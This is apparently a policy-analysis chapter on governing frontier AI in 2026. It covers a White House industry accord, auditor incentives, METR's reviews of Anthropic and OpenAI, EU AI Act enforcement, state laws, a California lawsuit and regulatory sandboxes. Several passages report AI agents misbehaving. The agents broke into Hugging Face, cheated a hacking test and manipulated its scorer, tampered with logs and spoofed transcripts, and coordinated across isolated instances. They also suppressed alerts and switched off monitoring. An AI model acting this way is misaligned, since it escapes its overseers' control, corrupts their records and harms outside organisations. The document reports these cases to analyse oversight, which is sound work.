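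A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, the same as a company with no security, and there are good reasons to keep security details private. Some of the sixteen companies may never have built a model strong enough for the promise to apply. People relying on public information couldn't tell these cases apart, so the promise gave them very little assurance. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

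The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further on paper. Sixteen companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 setting out which risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The White House commitments contained no such promise. However, each company set its own limits and could change them later.

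Nobody was responsible for settling disputes about the promise either. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking it, because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the model's safety documentation only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the dispute went no further.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. (The White House's later statements list Musk's SpaceX instead of xAI.) Trump posted the text online that day, although his officials were still refusing to publish the framework for reviewing models before release. It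 fills one page, followed by a page of signatures, and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
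3. **An independent external auditor** or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer could matter a good deal inside a company because its reports go to the board, whose directors can overrule the chief executive. Without it, an engineer's warning can stall with a manager who wants to launch. But as Mascellino describes the text, no layer sends the reports to the government or the public.

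The design came from one of the companies it covers. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, got the idea in a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg then sent a draft to the other guests ahead of a White House lunch, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, helped gather support. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that two of Politico's sources credited Huang and administration officials with helping shape the text. Meta, which the White House had publicly urged in June to submit its models for review, therefore drafted the terms of its own supervision in about a week.

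Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign the accord. Both companies build their own models and were already heavily involved in checking frontier models. Microsoft had a testing agreement with CAISI, and Amazon's researchers had found the bypass that led to the June export controls.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also describes it as self-regulation. The accord belongs at that end of the scale from self-regulation to command because no public authority can enforce its terms, even though industry helped write them, as it does in co-regulation. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Zuckerberg both called it a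 start, though Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed content with it as it was.

The government's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted a charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, would lead a working group on the accord, while a defence official built a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. The task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. They discussed no new rules for punishing either, but after the export controls of June a developer could reasonably suspect that they would use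 an existing rule to do so.

### Five deadlines and what they leave open

On 3 December officials met the six signatories and agreed the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement:

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
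| Engage an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive the report two years later and still meet every deadline in the table. The commitment on the board committee is even weaker, because each company only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

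The deadlines are also in an odd order. Companies hire their auditors a month before they need any standards for them to apply. The board committee is due to review compliance by the day the standards are due, probably before any auditor has reported. The standards are "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own, and an auditor can honestly report that a company passed an undemanding standard. The signatories did agree in September to meet regularly and develop common standards, which would help if the strictest signatories had the most influence.

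Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Under ordinary law, the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for deceiving its customers, so a company that claimed an audit it never commissioned would be taking a risk. That law would not apply to a company that openly admitted it was running late, because it would not be deceiving anyone.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, instead of contacting each one separately. This is convenient for officials, but it also lets the companies agree beforehand on what to tell the government.

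### What an outside auditor gets to see

Hiring an auditor accomplishes little until the company and the auditor agree on who pays, what the auditor may see, who may cut material from the report and who may read it. METR investigated OpenAI in August 2026, before publishing its study of Anthropic's research, and the terms of the two jobs differed considerably.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the OpenAI investigation was also unpaid. An auditor with no fee to lose has less reason to be lenient, but it still needs the company to grant it access next time. METR has few other companies to turn to, since the past partners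 it lists in assessing risk (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) make up most of the American industry.

The work at Anthropic was the larger of the two. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI to find out how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change came from AI doing the research.

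Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR settled on roughly twice the historical rate for well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

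No outsider could have produced these figures from Anthropic's products alone, and METR published how uncertain it was about them. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had a policy on automated research would have learned none of this.

Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had six days to investigate on OpenAI's premises after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents took four hours to develop a universal cheat for the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board, and 700 joined the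 attack.

In that investigation, OpenAI defined the incident as the week from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators mostly kept to that week. They could be frank about everything they found in it and still miss what happened outside it. By noze's account, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Like a bank's auditor, a frontier developer's auditor has to consider whether managers have altered the records, but also whether the AI system has, perhaps without anyone at the company knowing.

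After reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. So far it has worked with companies that chose to give it access, but the accord's auditors may have to review unwilling ones.

### Who may cut the report

OpenAI seems to have used its redaction power sparingly. The investigators state in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the report.

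Anthropic redacted much more, although METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. To make up for the missing evidence, METR added a table of the important items it could and could not discuss. Some were hard to describe without revealing confidential information. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who wanted to disagree with METR could not tell whether the evidence would support them.

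Anthropic's concern about helping other developers may well be justified. A detailed account of how a company doubled its pace of research would be very useful to its competitors, and if the worry is that everyone is moving too fast, publishing it would make the problem worse. But the best evidence of acceleration will nearly always be of this kind, so a public report can't include it even if the company is willing. A sensible solution, which the accord does not call for, would be to give the full version to a government body with secure facilities, such as CAISI, and have that body announce whether the redacted version gives a materially different impression.

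Even with the cuts, METR's access to both versions of Anthropic's August risk report was useful. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was accurate but more reassuring than the private report, and only someone who had read both could point that out.

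The terms also varied in Anthropic's earlier reviews, so a reader has to check what the auditor was allowed to judge in each one. In March, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users, and commented on the cuts planned for the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, notes that the company had not asked for comment on any specific redactions. That section relied heavily on private tests and a private survey of staff, and METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate.

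In May METR (2026) still publicly criticised the same February section, writing that it did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's view, the staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people are bad at estimating such things. Three months later Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access. So at least once, an auditor criticised a developer in public and afterwards got more access. This is good evidence about Anthropic and METR in 2026, but weaker evidence about commercial firms that depend on audit fees, which many of the accord's auditors may turn out to be.

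### Auditors who want to be hired again

Suppose that Corvane, the invented developer, asks two audit firms for quotes. The first wants access to internal models, a free choice of tests and six months. The second would interview some managers and finish in three weeks. Both would meet the accord's deadline of 31 December. Corvane's safety team may prefer the first firm, but its finance department may prefer the second. If the first firm keeps losing business this way, it will have a reason to ask for less access and time.

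A field experiment in India shows how much the terms on which auditors are hired can matter. Industrial plants in Gujarat had to have their pollution audited, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed these terms for a random half of the plants studied. Each of these plants was assigned an auditor by lottery, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. Under the old terms, auditors had reported many readings just below the legal limit. Under the new terms, they were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

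Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as under the old terms in Gujarat. The arrangement may be worse for frontier AI in one respect, because a specialist in frontier models has perhaps ten possible clients, while an auditor of factories has hundreds, so losing one would seriously harm the specialist's business.

Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a more ambitious plan. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can show they are able to deliver them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The regulator would work out the detailed rules and tests, apply them to its clients and keep improving them, since a cheaper or less intrusive way of reaching the required outcomes would win it customers. The government would supervise a few regulators instead of trying to keep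 up with every model.

Unlike the accord, this arrangement would not let developers opt out. The regulator would also set requirements for its client, whereas the accord's auditor only reports on the client's own controls. A private firm can also pay enough to attract people who understand frontier models, which CAISI struggles to do on $10 million a year.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the licence to stop regulators from competing to be lenient. Without that check, Corvane would pick the most lenient licensed regulator, just as it would pick the most lenient auditor, and the other regulators would lower their standards to compete. The government can suspend or remove a regulator whose clients fail to meet the government's targets, and a regulator that loses its licence loses every client at once, so being lax would be bad for its business.

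That answer works well where failures are common enough to count. A government that licensed regulators for self-driving cars could compare their clients' accident rates after a year and remove the worst regulators. This comparison wouldn't work for catastrophic risks from AI, because a lax regulator and a strict one might both go ten years without a disaster, and the government might not see a clear difference between them until one happened. It could instead repeat a sample of each regulator's tests, as in Gujarat, and see whether the results agree. CAISI or AISI could do this, but they would need more staff and a right of access that neither has today.

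A government also has to be willing to revoke a regulator's licence. If only two or three organisations in the country can assess a frontier model, revoking one licence could leave several developers with no regulator, and officials would be tempted to issue a warning instead. The threat is therefore credible only if other regulators can take over, and regulators need years of steady work to become competent. Six companies hiring auditors at once might help to create those extra regulators.

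*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary version. A private body authorised by the government would certify developers that joined, and they would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If the government withdrew the body's authority, those developers would lose both their certificates and their legal protection, which gives them a reason to care about their certifier's reputation. The scheme would also leave people harmed by a certified model with fewer ways to get compensation, a serious drawback if the certifier is lax.

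The accord could adopt some of this without a new regulator. CAISI could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign them by lottery, the six companies could pay into a common fund, and each auditor could send the government its full report by a fixed date. The companies might agree to this without being required to. But a company that drew an auditor it disliked could leave, since the accord has no penalty for leaving.

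## Laws that back up cooperation in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of co-regulation for frontier models. A company that violates it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide sales, whereas abandoning the White House accord breaks no law. California and New York have passed narrower laws, but Congress has not yet passed one.

### What the AI Act requires

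The Act, adopted in 2024, sets basic rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer can argue for an exception, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can apply the stricter rules to a model below that threshold if it considers the model just as capable.

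A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may happen while the model is still in training. Officials can therefore know that it exists before anyone can buy it, although a model that a company never plans to offer in Europe may escape the rule. The developer then has four further duties:

1. test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would
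2. assess and reduce the systemic risks
3. record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
4. protect the model, and the hardware that holds it, against theft and intrusion

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names the dangers that developers have to address, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. These duties have applied since August 2025. The AI Act doesn't specify which tests are good enough or how low a risk has to be. A separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, covers both questions.

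### How companies helped to write the Code

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. About a thousand companies, researchers, campaign groups and others could comment. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which campaigners criticised as privileged access.

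Parts of the text became looser during drafting. The second draft included performance indicators to measure whether a company kept its commitments, but the third dropped them. The third draft also moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider. The final Code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

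Both developers and some governments had wanted a shorter and less prescriptive text, so the changes alone don't prove that industry lobbying caused them. One demanding rule that survived requires signatories to let independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can do this work.

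Companies were consulted on the wording of the Code, but they have more power over how it applies to them, because each signatory writes its own safety framework and decides which level of risk it will accept. The signatory must give the AI Office this framework, along with a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. Under the Code, the AI Office could take up a complaint like the one British parliamentarians made about Google DeepMind's late safety documents.

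Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet their duties under the Act either way. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, and the Commission checks it against the Code's terms instead of asking it to justify its own method. The Commission can also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers who don't sign must meet the requirements of the Code's three chapters in another way.

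OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were on the first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. A year later, Meta drafted the White House accord, which has no penalties.

### What the AI Office can do

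The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission says its preferred tool is still "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and developers discuss how to reduce risks. It expects these to continue and perhaps intensify. If they fail, the office has four formal powers.

The European Commission can request information from a company, which must answer. If the company doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

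The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model if a company's documents don't settle whether the company complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt an investigation by sending the office a formal alert.

**It can require measures** ranging from better safeguards to withdrawing or recalling a model from the European market. The Act's term for this is a "request", but a company that disregards it can face a fine.

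Under the AI Act, the EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Anthropic's sales had reached a rate of $47 billion a year by May, and 3% of that would be $1.4 billion.

Under the Act, a developer can release a model when it chooses, without a licence, but the Commission can reverse that decision in Europe afterwards. The US Commerce Department did much the same to Anthropic in June, but the Commission has to follow a procedure. Before it fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or change the fine.

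In 2026, amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. Before the amendments passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the proposed delay would not directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models. The Act's original timetable gives models already on the EU market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, so ComplianceHub advises companies to keep careful records of launch dates. This grace period will soon matter little to frontier developers because they replace their models so quickly.

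### The first inquiries

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers had received no safety request because officials had been in close dialogue with them for months.

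Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three other organisations. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, and both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

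The Commission's public tone hardened too. On 11 September, a spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

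By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So the EU has used the first of its four powers over frontier developers, but there is no public sign that it has compelled access to a model, ordered a safeguard or imposed a fine.

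An investigation would face a legal obstacle because the Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) argue that this exemption means the Act doesn't apply to the incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, which strengthens their case. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", since the agents attacked real servers. But the Act's definition of that phrase is written for planned product trials and doesn't easily fit a test that escaped by accident.

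The lawyers probably have the better argument about the test itself. The AI Office has a stronger case when it asks how a company secures and monitors the models it already sells in Europe, because the duties clearly apply there. But if the courts read the exemption broadly, a law meant to address loss of control would miss some of the most serious cases so far.

The office also has to decide how far to trust what companies report. An open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. According to Uuk, the signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results, which would require staff. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose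 models by 2030, and Lawfare reports that the group considers the planned staffing and budget inadequate. Complaints about slow enforcement and limited resources were also growing within the EU by October, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

### California and New York

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier models and asked a group of experts for advice. The next year he signed SB 53, which is less strict and relies mainly on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill that would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

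| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main safety documents | Framework and model reports, sent to the AI Office by Code signatories | Published framework and a report on each new model | Published framework and model reports |
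| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| May officials test a model? | Yes | No | No |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

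California's SB 53 lets each large developer decide what to put in its safety framework, much as the EU's Code does. But breaking a published framework is illegal, so its promises are enforceable, unlike those in the White House accord. The law also covers models that only employees use. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and a separate part plans CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

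New York assigns an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish an annual report. Neither state can demand a model and test it. If a company reports that a model is safe, the state has no routine way to verify this.

Going by Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the American compute threshold. If California counts compute the same way, SB 53's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model doesn't apply to them, even though some were among the strongest models in the world. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can change it without a new act. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

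The fines are small too. A $1 million fine equals about eleven minutes of Anthropic's sales in May. A developer that depends on customers' trust may fear the publicity of a violation more than the fine.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state had opened a formal investigation in August and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta now accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

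The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs over several weeks that agents were getting out. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

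Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

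The complaint's front page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still come into the case. But SB 53 was written for mass casualties and can fail to cover a large cyberattack like this one, which physically harmed no one. Loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is also reportable, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke the deception.

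If the state wins, a court could impose specific safety measures on a frontier developer, which neither state law allows officials to do by themselves. But the case could take years, and the judge would have to decide technical questions that no California agency is equipped to test.

### Congress and the states

Congress has considered much stronger powers. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing an advanced model, with fines of at least $1 million a day. On 24 September 2026 the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce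 Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation lasting a year.

On 29 September, the day Trump and the six companies signed their accord, one senator blocked a bill for mandatory safety review. The Senate can pass a bill quickly only if no member objects, so one objection is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Supporters would have to get committee time and a floor vote, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

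Opponents of state AI regulation have also struggled to block it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It also reports that members of both parties circulated a draft bill in June 2026 that would set federal rules and temporarily override some state AI laws.

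A strong federal standard that overrode state law would give developers one set of rules instead of several. Overriding state law without such a standard could remove the only American laws that specifically require frontier developers to disclose their safety plans. A temporary override has the same problem, because frontier models may change a great deal before it expires.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Concerns about AI and data centres contributed to the result, according to voter surveys cited by the *Financial Times* and relayed by Uuk. The new majority can hold hearings, demand documents and set the agenda, and the secret review framework gives it good reason to do so. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. A law that made the accord's audits a legal duty would have a better chance than a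 licensing system, since the accord leaves room for such a law. Even so, the accord's signatories might resist an auditor they could not choose.

### Would a law work better than a promise?

A statute also applies to companies that would never volunteer. Meta could refuse to sign the EU's Code, but it still has to comply with the Act. Binding rules help careful developers, because competitors can't save time by skipping the tests that careful developers run. A law also protects companies from the government. Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey a private letter, whereas a developer facing an order from the Commission can find out which rule it is accused of breaking and go to court.

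The public learns less from these laws than it might expect. California requires companies to publish their frameworks, but Europe's most detailed model reports go to the AI Office, and few people outside it know what OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Commission. Legislators can at least question the officials who hold this information, and in Europe, employees can report suspected violations to the AI Office through a secure European Commission channel.

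The objection that laws move slowly is serious. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for frontier models more than five years later. A threshold that seemed sensible in 2025, such as 10^26, can miss important models a year later. Legislators can guard against this by fixing the duties in law and letting an agency update the technical details, as the EU does, though that gives unelected officials more power and companies another place to lobby.

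Companies may also do only the minimum the law requires. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used for training, and Euractiv found that many had supplied only cursory information or none. This was before enforcement began, so fines may lead to better summaries, but they can't make companies disclose information that the rules don't require.

Boone reports that Bonta's California suit cites two of OpenAI's own disclosures against the company. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta is entitled to cite these disclosures, and a developer shouldn't escape responsibility by admitting a problem, but another company's lawyers might now advise its researchers to publish less. Lawmakers could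 reduce that risk by lowering penalties for companies that disclose problems promptly and completely, and keeping the heaviest ones for companies that hide what they know.

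## Regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act also requires each EU country to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under relaxed or specially agreed rules. Companies join by choice, as with a testing agreement, but in a sandbox the government has something valuable to offer in return. It can let a company do what a rule would otherwise forbid, or explain how the rule applies before the company spends money on a product that might break it.

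### From application to exit

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, set up the first regulatory sandbox in 2015 and took in its first firms a year later. It wanted to help fintechs, companies with new kinds of financial technology. Many of them struggled to raise money, partly because investors could not tell how regulators would treat their products. More than 50 countries have since copied the idea. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, describe the British process in four steps:

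1. The firm applies with a plan for its test. It has to show that the product is a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers, and that it has safeguards for customers.
2. The FCA selects firms and gives each one a case officer, who helps to design the test and explains which rules apply. By July 2019 it had accepted 118 of 375 applicants.
3. The firm offers the product to a limited set of customers for six months and reports regularly to the FCA.
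4. The firm submits a final report, leaves the sandbox and can apply for permanent authorisation.

In some sandboxes the regulator only interprets the rules, while in others it can waive them. The FCA mostly interpreted them. It could relax some of its own rules but could not set aside an act of Parliament. A waiver, unlike advice about a rule, may remove protection from customers, and the FCA did not insure them against losses from the products on trial.

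### What the British sandbox did for start-ups

Cornelli and colleagues measured the sandbox's effect by comparing firms already in it with firms that would enter in a later round. This is fairer than a comparison with fintechs in general, because the FCA had picked both groups. The main sample had 56 firms and ran from 2014 to mid-2019. Entering the sandbox raised a firm's chance of attracting investment in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. The amount raised grew by about 15%, or $700,000, over two years. When the researchers matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms outside the sandbox, they found almost the same increase in funding.

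The effect was stronger for small and young firms, and for money from foreign and first-time investors, who knew least about the company. It was weaker for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. So the sandbox probably helped by reassuring investors and explaining the rules to people who did not know them. Most of the extra money came in the first year, which suggests investors treated admission as a kind of certificate.

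Firms did not enter the sandbox at random. A firm might have applied just as its product was becoming attractive, in which case it would have raised some of the money anyway. The study's survival figures are weaker evidence still. By early 2022, 75% of the sandbox firms were still in business, against 60% of the matched outsiders. But the outsiders may include firms that the FCA had rejected, so part of the gap could reflect the FCA's skill at choosing firms.

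Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, also found benefits that spread beyond the participating firms. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to measure the effects on consumers, and did not study whether the sandbox led the FCA to write better rules.

The British government has claimed a much larger effect than the 15% estimate supports. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), its plan for an AI sandbox, forecast that participating companies would receive 6.6 times more investment than they would without one.

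### The AI versions

AI sandboxes differ mostly in who may relax which rules:

| Scheme | Who may relax what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU national sandboxes | National authorities can spare participants fines under the AI Act | Required in every member state by 2 August 2027 |
| EU-level sandbox | The AI Office would run it | Planned for 2027 |
| UK advisory AI Growth Lab | Nobody; regulators explain existing rules | Launched in June 2026 |
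| UK AI Growth Lab with waivers | Ministers could relax rules that Parliament had listed | Planned |
| US SANDBOX Act | A White House office could waive federal regulations | Stalled in Congress |
| Utah's learning laboratory | The state's AI office can relax state rules | Running |
| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Nobody; specialist firms test applications | Running |

The AI Omnibus gave EU governments another year beyond the original deadline of 2 August 2026 to set up national sandboxes, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). If a company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaking the AI Act during the trial, but the company remains liable to anyone it harms. The AI Office may also open an EU-wide sandbox, in which small firms would have priority, according to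 the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. ERTICO expects it to open during 2027, according to its *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

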